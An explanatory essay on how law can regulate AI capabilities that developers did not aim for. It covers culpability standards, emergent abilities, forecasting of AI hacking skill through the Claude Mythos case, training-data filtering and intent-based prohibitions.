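# Regulating AI capabilities that nobody set out to build

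## What a legal trigger is, and what it means to intend a result

A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT and similar assistants. Developers train these models on very large collections of data, and training also produces unplanned capabilities, some of them dangerous. A capability is unplanned if the developer did not set it as a goal of training, whether or not anyone could have foreseen it.

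A legal rule applies only when a certain fact, called its trigger, is present. The trigger for a speeding fine is the car's speed, regardless of the driver's reasons. A theft charge depends partly on whether the person meant to keep the goods. Many rules about dangerous technology also depend on intent or purpose, and apply only if someone intended a result or a maker sold a product for a particular use. These rules may not cover an AI ability that nobody intended or advertised, however much damage it could do.

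### How developers make a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. Developers first collect and filter a huge number of examples from across the internet. In the next stage, pretraining, a language model receives a stretch of text and predicts what follows. When the prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of the connections between its simple processing units. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a lot of information but is not yet a good assistant.

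Further training turns the base model into something people can use. In fine-tuning, developers keep training the model on a chosen set of examples, such as radiology images. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and receives a score. Training then adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. The score may come from people who compare answers or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right. Developers alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

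Last, developers connect the model to other software. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and content processing. Many systems also include a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers. The filter sits between the user and the model, so it does not change what the model can do. If a developer publishes the weights for download, anyone can run the model without the filter.

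The distinction between a model and a system can decide who is held responsible for a harm. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, while a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface. One of their cases is AlienChat, a Chinese app whose developers a court convicted of producing obscene material. The court faulted the app's developers rather than the underlying model because it found that the components added at the system level had elicited the material.

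The developer chooses the data, the scoring and the amount of computing, and the training procedure finds weights that score well. Nobody writes abilities into the model by hand. Developers find out what a model can do by testing it, because the weights can't yet be read for a full list of its abilities, and even after testing they may not be sure. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of research aims, describes the science of testing for dangerous abilities as "not fully mature". Product law developed around makers who knew roughly what they had made, whereas these developers may not know everything their models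 can do.

### Capability, propensity and use

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. Use is distinct from both and refers to what a person does with the system.

A capable system can still behave badly. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but is biased by gender or age. It could produce the best allocation, but it assigns work unfairly because of its propensity, meaning how it tends to behave. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a single model, notes that propensities, like capabilities, can arise without anyone teaching them.

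Capabilities and propensities also behave differently under measurement. In the standard statistical model of test-taking, the probability of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a sets how steeply success rises near that difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. In this model, more ability never lowers the chance of success. For propensities, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves, one rising past a lower limit and the other falling past an upper limit, so success is likely only between the limits. In their example, a system must pick the fuller of two pots but has a preference for red. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red produces the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, the system can have a much stronger preference and still choose correctly.

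A capability therefore suits a simple legal threshold, above which a duty applies. A propensity is harder to regulate that way, because how much of it is too much depends on the task. Regulators have nonetheless started to ask about both. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary document on how developers of the most advanced models can comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code says developers must consider a model's propensities, such as a tendency to make things up, and its circumstances, such as how closely people oversee it.

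*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes having a capability from successfully demonstrating it. An evaluator sees only the demonstration, so failing a test is weaker evidence that a system lacks a capability than passing is that it has one.

### The ladder of mental states

The law attributes intentions to people and companies, not to the models that have the capabilities and propensities. Criminal law grades these intentions, and the clearest statement of the grades is the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, drafted for US states to copy. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, a teaching note for law students, explains that the Code was meant to replace older words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning. *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022)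 reviews the law of twenty-five states whose provisions on guilty states of mind draw on the Code.

Suppose a gardener burns a heap of branches and the fire destroys a neighbour's wooden shed. The damage is the same in every version of this case that follows.

The top rung is purpose, where the result is the person's "conscious object". Here, the gardener lit the fire to burn down the shed. This still counts as purpose if the plan was conditional, for example on the neighbour being away that day.

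Knowledge comes next. The gardener would be glad if the shed survived, but the branches are piled against its wall, and the gardener is aware that the shed is practically certain to catch fire.

A reckless gardener "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". On a dry, windy day, the gardener notices sparks landing near the shed and carries on. A negligent gardener never thinks about the wind, although any reasonable person would have. In both cases, the Code also requires a gross deviation from how a reasonable person would behave. Civil courts, which deal with compensation rather than punishment, usually require only an ordinary lack of care. Negligence involves foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the same position would have expected the result.

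Strict liability requires no state of mind. If a local bylaw fines anyone whose fire spreads, the gardener pays even if the air had been still, a hose lay ready, and a freak gust carried one ember over the fence. The Code calls this absolute liability and mostly confines it to minor offences. The New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability*, one state's enacted version, likewise requires one of the four mental states for murder, felonies and misdemeanours, but allows conviction for a "violation" without any.

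Proof of a more culpable mental state always satisfies a rule that requires a less culpable one, so a gardener who burned the shed on purpose also meets a requirement of recklessness. If a statute names no mental state, the *Model Penal Code* sets the minimum at recklessness.

Now put a developer in the gardener's place. A company trains a model to write software, and the model turns out to be good at breaking into other people's computers. By definition the company did not aim for that ability in training, which rules out purpose. It rules out nothing else. The company may have been practically certain that the ability would appear, or have seen a serious risk and pressed on, or have failed to think about something obvious. "Unplanned" therefore describes only the top of the ladder, and a good deal of confusion in this area comes from treating it as if it meant "innocent". An intent-based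 rule, one that applies only if somebody aimed at the forbidden result or knew of it, covers the top two rungs. (The Code itself reserves the word "intentionally" for purpose alone.)

Timing also matters because the Code treats results and circumstances differently. During training, a dangerous ability is a result that has not happened yet, and a company knows about it only if it is aware that the ability is practically certain to emerge. Once a test has revealed the ability, it becomes a circumstance surrounding the next decision, such as whether to release the model. Awareness that the ability exists is then enough for knowledge, and so is awareness of a high probability that it exists, unless the company actually believes it does not. A company could therefore gain knowledge after training even if the model's weights stay the same.

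### Five kinds of trigger

A town that wanted fewer burnt sheds could write its rule in several ways, each with a counterpart in AI or weapons regulation.

| Trigger | The rule applies when | The town's version | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's intent | a person aimed at the forbidden result or knew of it | no lighting fires to destroy property | internal messages, plans, testimony |
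| Intended purpose | the maker presents the product for a regulated use | safety standards for anything sold as a garden incinerator | labels, instructions, marketing |
| General-purpose criterion | someone holds a material without a permitted purpose, or in types or quantities that do not fit one | no storing petrol, except for permitted purposes and in fitting amounts | declarations, stocks, inspections |
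| Capability | the thing can do what the rule specifies, whatever its maker wanted | a permit for any burner that can throw a flame above a set height | tests |
| Outcome | a specified harm, or an incident close to one, occurs | whoever lights a fire pays for what it burns | incident reports, court findings |

The general-purpose criterion comes from the treaties on chemical and biological weapons and is unrelated to general-purpose AI models. Like the intent trigger, it depends on purpose, but it forbids everything unless the holder has an acceptable purpose for it.

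The triggers also apply at different times. A town can test a burner before anyone buys it, but the duty to pay for a burnt shed begins only after the fire. The intended-purpose rule depends on what the manufacturer chooses to print on the box, which makes it easy to enforce but also fairly easy to avoid. Only the intent rule requires the town to prove someone's state of mind.

### What governments have written so far

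Sun and colleagues find that early definitions of AI systems rested on an implicit assumption that a system would do the tasks its designers had built and trained it for. They screened 896 academic papers and collected more than 80 definitions from governments, standards bodies and other organisations. They date the move away from this assumption to 2022 and 2023. A 2022 definition from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group that campaigns on AI risks, referred to "multiple intended and unintended purposes". Another, by Gutierrez and colleagues, covered systems that can do tasks for which they were "not intentionally and specifically trained".

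Both of those were only proposals. The EU's AI Act, enacted in 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, however the provider puts it on the market. The definition does not mention unintended purposes, but its effect is similar because it does not depend on what the developer was trying to achieve. However, a definition only establishes what a law is about, and the duties and prohibitions attached to it can have quite different triggers.

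*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, a working paper by Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (August 2026), has the best count of those prohibitions. "Middle powers" are places that influence AI regulation but host no developer of the most advanced models. The twenty include the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. The paper covers laws, guidance, strategies and bills up to 30 July 2026 and sorts each prohibition by its target. A capability prohibition applies to what a system can do, regardless of use. A use prohibition applies to a particular application, regardless of capability, and an outcome prohibition to a harmful result, regardless of design or intent.

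Of 127 prohibitions, 90 target a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the use prohibitions are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability prohibitions, or roughly five across all twenty jurisdictions. The United Arab Emirates, Australia and India account for 19 of the 24 capability prohibitions, and much of the Emirati and Australian material is guidance.

None of the 127 capability prohibitions defines a level of ability at which it takes effect. Schwab and colleagues give examples concerning loss of control, the risk that people can no longer correct or stop a system. Emirati ethics documents rule out systems that autonomously hurt or deceive people. An assessment framework in New South Wales refers to limits on self-replication and to real-time kill switches, while India's guidelines require human approval for critical actions. The EU's Code of Practice frames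 the matter as a duty not to proceed. No two of these share a threshold. Only one prohibition in the collection concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive hacking ability.

The survey leaves out defence and national security, as well as the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. It covers twenty deliberately chosen jurisdictions and warns against generalising from them. A ban on a use may require purpose, negligence or no particular state of mind. The survey's coding records what each prohibition targets but not which of these it requires, so it doesn't show how many of the 90 use prohibitions are intent-based.

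There is also a case for regulating how AI is used. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument the survey sets out to examine, holds that countries without a leading developer have little hope of constraining one abroad and should concentrate on how people deploy AI at home. Schwab and colleagues partly accept this, and suggest reading the emphasis on deployment as a deliberate choice rather than a failed attempt to govern models. That seems fair to a government that can neither license nor tax the developer. But a regulator can test for an unplanned capability before release, whereas a ban on a use applies only after somebody has found the capability and put it to the forbidden use.

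## How training produces abilities nobody aimed for, and how far they can be foreseen

When people say that nobody set out to build an AI ability, they may mean that the developer did not aim for it, did not expect it, or could not prevent it. Only the first has to be true for the ability to count as unplanned. For instance, a company that trains a model on huge amounts of program code could foresee that the model might learn something about breaking programs, even if the company did not aim for that.

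### Predictable loss, surprising abilities

Developers track pretraining with a single number, the loss, which falls as the model's predictions of text improve. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add weights, data and computing. Given enough data, a model with N weights has a loss of roughly L = (c/N)^α, where c is a constant and α is about 0.076. A model with ten times as many weights therefore has a loss about 16% lower. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws. A company can use them to estimate a large model's loss from small trial runs before paying to train it. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) attributes the surge of investment in AI during the 2020s largely to faith in these laws.

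A forecast of a model's loss does not show which skills the model will gain. Internet text comes from people arguing about politics, doing mathematics and recalling history, so a model that gets better at predicting the text also gets better at imitating those activities. Kearns recounts that the inventors of the transformer, the design behind practically all of today's language models, proposed it in 2017 specifically for machine translation. Two years later, other researchers found that enlarging such models and feeding them internet text also seemed to make them better at summarising, judging the sentiment of a passage and drawing inferences.

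In 2022, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that the loss is predictable but particular abilities can appear abruptly. One of their examples was three-digit addition in OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Versions with fewer than 6 billion weights got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the 175-billion version got 80%. The smooth loss curve did not show where addition would start to work. They concluded that developers and governments would struggle to anticipate what a new model could do.

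Jason Wei and colleagues gave the phenomenon its usual name later that year, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They collected dozens of examples, including arithmetic and exam questions across many subjects. Their definition is based on model size, regardless of what the developer intended. A company may enlarge a model hoping that it will learn arithmetic, which makes the ability emergent but not unplanned. An unplanned capability may also grow gradually from one model to the next, visible to anyone who tests for it.

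### How scoring can create a jump

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model earns a mark only if it gets every step right. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it earns the mark with probability p¹⁰.

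| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of correct steps | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

If a model's accuracy on each step of a ten-step task rises from 0.5 to 0.9, an examiner who gives partial credit will notice a large improvement, while one who marks only the final answer will see the model go from almost always failing to succeeding a third of the time. A further rise to 0.99 is a small change per step, but it takes the model from mostly failing to nearly always passing. The effect is stronger on longer tasks. With a hundred steps, an accuracy of 0.9 per step gives a success rate of about 0.003%, 0.99 gives 37%, and 0.999 gives 90%.

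When Schaeffer and colleagues re-scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, most of the sudden jumps turned into steady improvement. In BIG-Bench, a large public collection of test tasks, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. They also produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported it, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

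This is a strong argument about measurement, but the jumps still matter. Harm often depends on finishing the task. An intruder who fails at the ninth of ten steps usually steals nothing, so the all-or-nothing score is the right one for some purposes. The calculation also treats the steps as equally hard and independent, whereas a real task may have one obstacle that stops a model every time. The argument does weaken a developer's excuse that the jump was unforeseeable. If step accuracy was rising steadily, someone who had thought of the task and measured its parts beforehand could have seen the jump coming.

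### Forecasting what a model will be able to do

Researchers have recently tried to forecast models' skills as well as their loss. They usually measure skills with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, but benchmarks are noisy. Kearns lists the familiar faults: questions leak into the training data, the answer key contains errors, and rewording a problem or changing the names in it can shift the score. Schaeffer identifies another problem, the choice of scoring rule.

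One response borrows from psychology. Researchers infer a few underlying abilities that would explain language models' scores on many tests, much as psychologists infer personality traits from questionnaires. The main "ability" inferred this way tends to be a stand-in for the model's size. Computer scientists have instead condensed the scores into a short summary and fitted scaling laws to it, but their method doesn't account for measurement error, so it fits the quirks of particular benchmarks too closely. Kearns combined the two approaches in a statistical model in which a language model's size influences its abilities, which in turn influence its scores, with an allowance for measurement error in the scores. Fitted to results from a public leaderboard, it predicted scores on benchmarks excluded from the fitting more accurately than the scaling-law method did. This is useful progress, but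 it still only forecasts scores on existing tests.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, forecasts hacking ability in particular. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each of its tasks, and works out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. The length would nearly triple in a year at the slower rate and grow nearly sixfold at the faster one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then beat both trends by a wide margin.

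The institute's trend did not depend on any single model, since the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when it left out models one at a time. Results from METR, a non-profit that runs similar measurements for software engineering, implied 4.2 months. But only six of the institute's tasks took experts eight hours or more, the longest took twelve, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI could therefore tell that the model was above the trend but not by how much, and could not say whether a faster trend had begun. Anyone following these figures in early 2026 had good reason to expect much better hacking skill within the year, but no good way to predict how large the next improvement would be.

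### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 as a general-purpose language model. It was better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at most things, but the company drew attention to its cybersecurity abilities. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write exploits for them when a user told it to. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to gain unauthorised access or control. Many of the flaws were ten or twenty years old, and the oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked for a working exploit in the evening and had one the next morning.

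Mythos Preview differed most from Opus 4.6 in writing exploits. A month earlier, the company had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Given a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When the experiment was repeated with Mythos Preview, it produced 181. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) later reported results from a new academic benchmark of 898 flaws that developers had since repaired. Within the two-hour limit, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them in the intended way, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

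Anthropic said it had not trained for these hacking skills. Carlini and colleagues write that the skills "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". On their account, the improvements that help a model repair a flaw also help it exploit one. If that is right, nobody planned the hacking skills, and a rule based on developers' intent would miss them.

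Anthropic had some warning, though. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a published account of the model and its tests, records that early signs during training pointed to very strong general abilities. Anthropic was worried enough to hold a 24-hour safety review, its first such review, before it let staff use the model widely. Internal use began on 24 February, and testing revealed the leap in hacking skill. The company also compared the model with its own trend across hundreds of benchmarks. The recent rate of improvement was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where the analysts placed the bend in the trend line.

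AISI tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level challenges that no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also ran the model through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had finished it. A later version of Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten attempts, and also completed a simulation of an industrial control system in three of ten.

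The network test is a small real example of the argument about scoring. The share of attacks completed rose from zero for every earlier model to three in ten, while the average number of steps rose from 16 for Opus 4.6 to 22. The step count makes the advance look like part of a steady climb, but completed attacks are closer to what a network's owner would worry about.

AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and often lacked ordinary protective tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had gained access. It could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones. The model's scores were still rising when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so the tests may understate what a determined user could get out of it.

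Anthropic limited access to the model to selected partners that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before others found them. The programme is called Project Glasswing. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that roughly 50 companies were given access, and that some critics thought the restriction overblown or a publicity move. Anthropic states that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks, did not require the restriction. The company made that decision separately, after seeing what the model could do.

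The restriction did not keep models of this level out of general use for long. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected such models to become widely available within six to twelve months. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported on 9 June that Anthropic was releasing Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as the new Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 passes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, but like any filter outside the model, this does not remove the ability itself.

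*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses public evidence to estimate the size of the jump. It combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure the writing of exploits, into one index. Mythos Preview came out about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Sceptics who had found the two models about equal were often looking at results from an early version of Mythos Preview or from benchmarks on which both models already scored near the maximum.

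Epoch AI was less sure of a large jump in finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and a similar surge of spending on older models could have produced much of the increase. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model improved more by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. The evidence for a large jump is therefore good for exploiting flaws but weak for finding them. A forecaster could also have allowed for a surprise like a seven-month lead, since the trend already implied that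 the ability would arrive later.

### Where the hacking skill came from

These measurements don't show whether Anthropic aimed for the skill. Another possible explanation is that the company trained the model on hacking tasks directly. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the result, and checking that an attack has worked is far easier than devising one. A model could practise on the many free programs available online. Anthropic had also built test environments to measure its models' hacking skill for safety purposes, and a test with automatic scoring needs little alteration to become a training exercise.

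The pattern of scores fits this explanation too. Mythos Preview improved enormously at hacking, a good deal at software engineering, and less in most other areas. A larger pretraining run tends to improve many abilities modestly, while a large gain in one area more often follows training aimed at that area, as happened earlier with competition mathematics and programming. If targeted training was the main cause, other developers could probably copy the result with existing models of ordinary size, and restricting one company's model would do little to delay the spread of the ability. But this argument is based on what is usual in the field, without inside knowledge of what Anthropic did.

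The best evidence on the other side comes from a later model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) states that the company intentionally avoided training both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on hacking tasks. Opus 5 still improved substantially at them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports a standardised version of the Firefox experiment, with 250 trials per model. Opus 4.8 wrote a full working exploit in 8.8% of trials, Opus 5 in 52.4% and Mythos 5 in 88.4%. In a separate test on open-source software, Opus 5 found flaws in 79.4% of targets and Mythos 5 in 80%, but Opus 5 completed only 4 full exploits, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

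If training without hacking tasks can raise a model's score from 8.8% to 52.4%, Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview is much more plausible, though not proven. The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is widest in exploitation, where targeted practice would help most, but a model that was simply stronger overall might show the same gap. In AISI's own network simulations, however, Opus 5 performed about as well as both Mythos models. Anthropic does not say in either document whether Mythos 5 had any training on hacking. Opus 5 also learned partly from text generated by other models, which could have passed on some of their skills even if no training task mentioned security.

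The company's wording also leaves room for training that builds these capabilities indirectly. It says it "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to have them, whereas it "intentionally avoided" training Opus 5 on such tasks. Much ordinary training falls between these two descriptions. A developer might reward a model for finding and fixing dangerous memory errors because customers want sound code, knowing that this also makes the model better at exploiting those errors. Whether that counts as aiming for hacking skill depends on how broadly one describes the aim. In the terms of the *Model Penal Code*, such a developer would lack purpose but might well have knowledge.

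Without the company's help, outsiders can measure what a model does, compare it with earlier models, and say whether the result was in line with a published trend. They can't tell from a model's answers what caused an ability, because the answers may be identical whether the skill came from general training or from training aimed at it. Anthropic holds two kinds of record that would do much to settle the Mythos dispute: the list of tasks in the model's reinforcement learning, and test scores from copies saved at intervals during training. A steady rise in hacking skill alongside coding skill would support Anthropic, while a sharp rise just after security exercises were added to the training would support its critics.

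Confidential inspection is one way around this. Anthropic attributed the model's above-trend progress to human researchers rather than to help from AI. It called its interviews with those researchers the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", and gave outside reviewers extra detail. A similar review could cover the training tasks. Without one, outsiders largely have to trust the company's claim that a capability was unplanned, even though the company benefits from that claim.

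### Keeping an ability out

Even an ability that a developer neither aimed for nor expected can be avoidable. The most direct method is to remove the relevant material from the data before training starts. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this method on knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, training a set of models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They used a list of technical terms to flag suspicious documents, then a small trained model to select which of those to discard. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

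The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology, and the researchers observed no decline on unrelated tasks. When they tried to restore the knowledge, the filtering held up through as many as 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word-sized pieces) of text about biological threats. Existing methods, which suppress knowledge after a model has learned it, failed more than ten times sooner. This matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove an outer filter or retrain the model but can't easily restore knowledge it never learned.

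The method has clear limits. A filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. The models were also small compared with those of leading companies, so the experiment doesn't show whether a much larger model would infer the missing knowledge from harmless sources. O'Brien and colleagues also thought filtering would suit harms that depend on precise knowledge better than tendencies such as toxic language, which means it can remove some capabilities but is less likely to fix a propensity.

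Anthropic researchers reported a related experiment in the same month, August 2025. They filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. On a test of harmful knowledge, this removed about a third of the model's advantage over random guessing, with no significant loss on the ordinary tasks they checked. Because most of the advantage remained, the experiment does not support a law that treats filtering as a complete solution.

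Hacking skill is harder to filter out of training than dangerous biology knowledge. A virology protocol is a fairly distinct piece of text, so a filter can discard it without removing much else. Skill at exploiting software draws on the same knowledge of how programs work and fail that makes a model valuable as a programmer. Anthropic has tried to separate the two. ITPro reports that while training Claude Opus 4.7, the company experimented with efforts to "differentially reduce" the model's hacking skill. The commentator thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged that this skill stayed close to that of Opus 4.6 while general ability rose. That result is consistent with the effort having worked, but there is no published version of Opus 4.7 trained without it for comparison.

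The results for Opus 5 suggest that the separation is difficult to maintain. Anthropic left out all hacking tasks, and the model still wrote working exploits in more than half of the Firefox trials. Leaving out the targeted practice may have kept its skill below that of Mythos 5. To reduce the skill much further, the company would probably have had to accept a model that was worse at programming, or stop training sooner. It could have done either, so even here "not preventable" would be too strong. Developers seem to sacrifice little by keeping out specialised biological knowledge, but a lot by keeping out an ability so closely tied to the main product.

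## Prohibitions that depend on the developer's intent

Anthropic left hacking tasks out of Claude Opus 5's training, but the model still learned to write exploits. If a law made it a crime to build an AI model for the purpose of hacking, Anthropic would have a good defence. A rival that deliberately trained an equally dangerous model to hack could be convicted if a prosecutor proved its intent. Supporters of such laws think this is right because only the rival did something wrong. Critics reply that the danger comes from what the models can do.

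### How an intent-based ban works

Under an intent-based ban, the prosecution has to prove both a forbidden act, such as making, selling or possessing something, and a mental state. This is usually purpose or knowledge, the two most culpable mental states in the *Model Penal Code*. Relying on intent also allows prosecution before the forbidden act is complete, so someone who tries to build a bomb and fails may still be guilty of an attempt.

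Courts cannot observe a person's purpose, so they infer it from what the person wrote, built and advertised. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), film studios sued two companies whose free software let people swap files, mostly in breach of copyright. The US Supreme Court held that a company is liable if it distributes a product in order to promote infringement. It found evidence of that purpose in the companies' internal messages and in their efforts to attract former users of Napster, a service notorious for illegal copying. The companies had also made no attempt to develop a filter, and their advertising revenue rose with use of the software. But the Court said the missing filter would not have been enough by itself, since the software also had substantial lawful uses. *Grokster* was a civil case, and criminal courts look at the same kinds of evidence but demand stronger proof.

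The records that best show an AI developer's intent would be its training tasks and the rules for scoring them. A rule that rewards a model for every test server it breaks into is strong evidence that the developer meant the model to learn hacking, whatever the company says publicly. Investigators would need the power to obtain these records.

It can also be unclear whose knowledge or intent counts as the developer's. One engineer may suspect something that no manager knows, and two teams may each hold half of the relevant facts. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court let a jury add together what a bank's employees separately knew. That approach remains contested, and it helps less in proving purpose, because combining people's knowledge does not create an aim that none of them had.

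Legislators sometimes make an offence easier to prove by requiring intention but not motive. *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, compares laws on sexually explicit deepfakes, which are fabricated images of real people. Some countries now have offences based on lack of consent, which require no proof of why the offender made the image. In England and Wales, it is an offence to intentionally create such an image without the person's consent or a reasonable belief that they consented, whether the motive was revenge, money or amusement.

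### Why courts ask for a guilty mind

The US Supreme Court considered a hidden capability in *Staples v. United States* (1994). Harold Staples owned a rifle that someone had altered with parts from a military model so that it could fire automatically. Federal law therefore treated it as a machine gun, and possessing an unregistered machine gun carried up to ten years in prison. Staples said the rifle had never fired automatically in his possession and that he did not know it could. The trial judge told the jury the prosecution did not have to prove he knew.

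The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two. The statute mentioned no mental state, but the Court applied a long-standing presumption that a serious crime requires a guilty mind. The prosecution therefore had to prove that Staples knew about the features that made his rifle a machine gun. The Court reasoned that many people lawfully own guns, and that Congress would have spoken more clearly if it had meant to imprison owners who did not know about such features. Britain's highest court had applied the same presumption in *Sweet v Parsley* (1969), when it quashed the conviction of a teacher whose tenants had smoked cannabis in her farmhouse without her knowledge.

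Part of the justification for making a prohibition depend on intent is fair notice. A developer can decide not to aim for hacking skill, but it can't know before training everything the finished model will be able to do. If making a model with a certain ability were a crime regardless of intent, every large training run would expose staff to a risk of prison that they could not measure.

Intent also distinguishes people who do the same thing for opposite reasons. A thief and a security tester may run the same program against the same bank, but the tester has the bank's permission. A ban on the program would stop both, and the bank would lose the person most likely to find its weaknesses before a thief does.

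*Staples* gives less protection to people who deal in obviously dangerous things. In *United States v. Freed* (1971), an earlier case about hand grenades, the Court did not require proof that the owner knew the grenades were unregistered, because nobody would be surprised to learn that the law restricts grenades. AI developers could argue that they are closer to the rifle owner in *Staples*, since most of what a general-purpose model does is harmless. That argument is fairly strong for a small company adapting someone else's model, but weaker for a leading developer that publishes a policy on catastrophic risks and tests its models for them.

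The presumption is also only a rule for interpreting criminal statutes, and legislators can override it with clear wording. It has less force when the penalty is small, or when a regulator wants a product withdrawn rather than anyone punished. The case for requiring a guilty mind is therefore a good reason not to imprison people for accidents, but it does not show that every rule about AI should depend on intent.

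### Tools made for crime

Legislators faced a similar problem with hacking software in the 1990s. The Budapest Convention of 2001, the Council of Europe's treaty on cybercrime, requires its members to outlaw certain tools as well as computer break-ins. Article 6 covers making, selling, importing or distributing hardware or software "designed or adapted primarily for the purpose of committing" one of the treaty's main offences, such as illegal access to a computer.

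The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* on the treaty records a long debate about this wording. The drafters considered covering only tools designed exclusively for crime, but feared that prosecutors could almost never prove that a tool had no other purpose. They also rejected covering every tool and relying entirely on the defendant's intent. They compromised on "primarily", which they expected to exclude most dual-use tools, meaning those with both lawful and criminal uses.

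Article 6 also requires the person to act intentionally, "without right", and with the direct intent that someone will use the device to commit an offence. The treaty separately exempts tools for authorised testing or for protecting a computer system. The Council of Europe gives the example of "cracking-devices" that companies design to test their own products.

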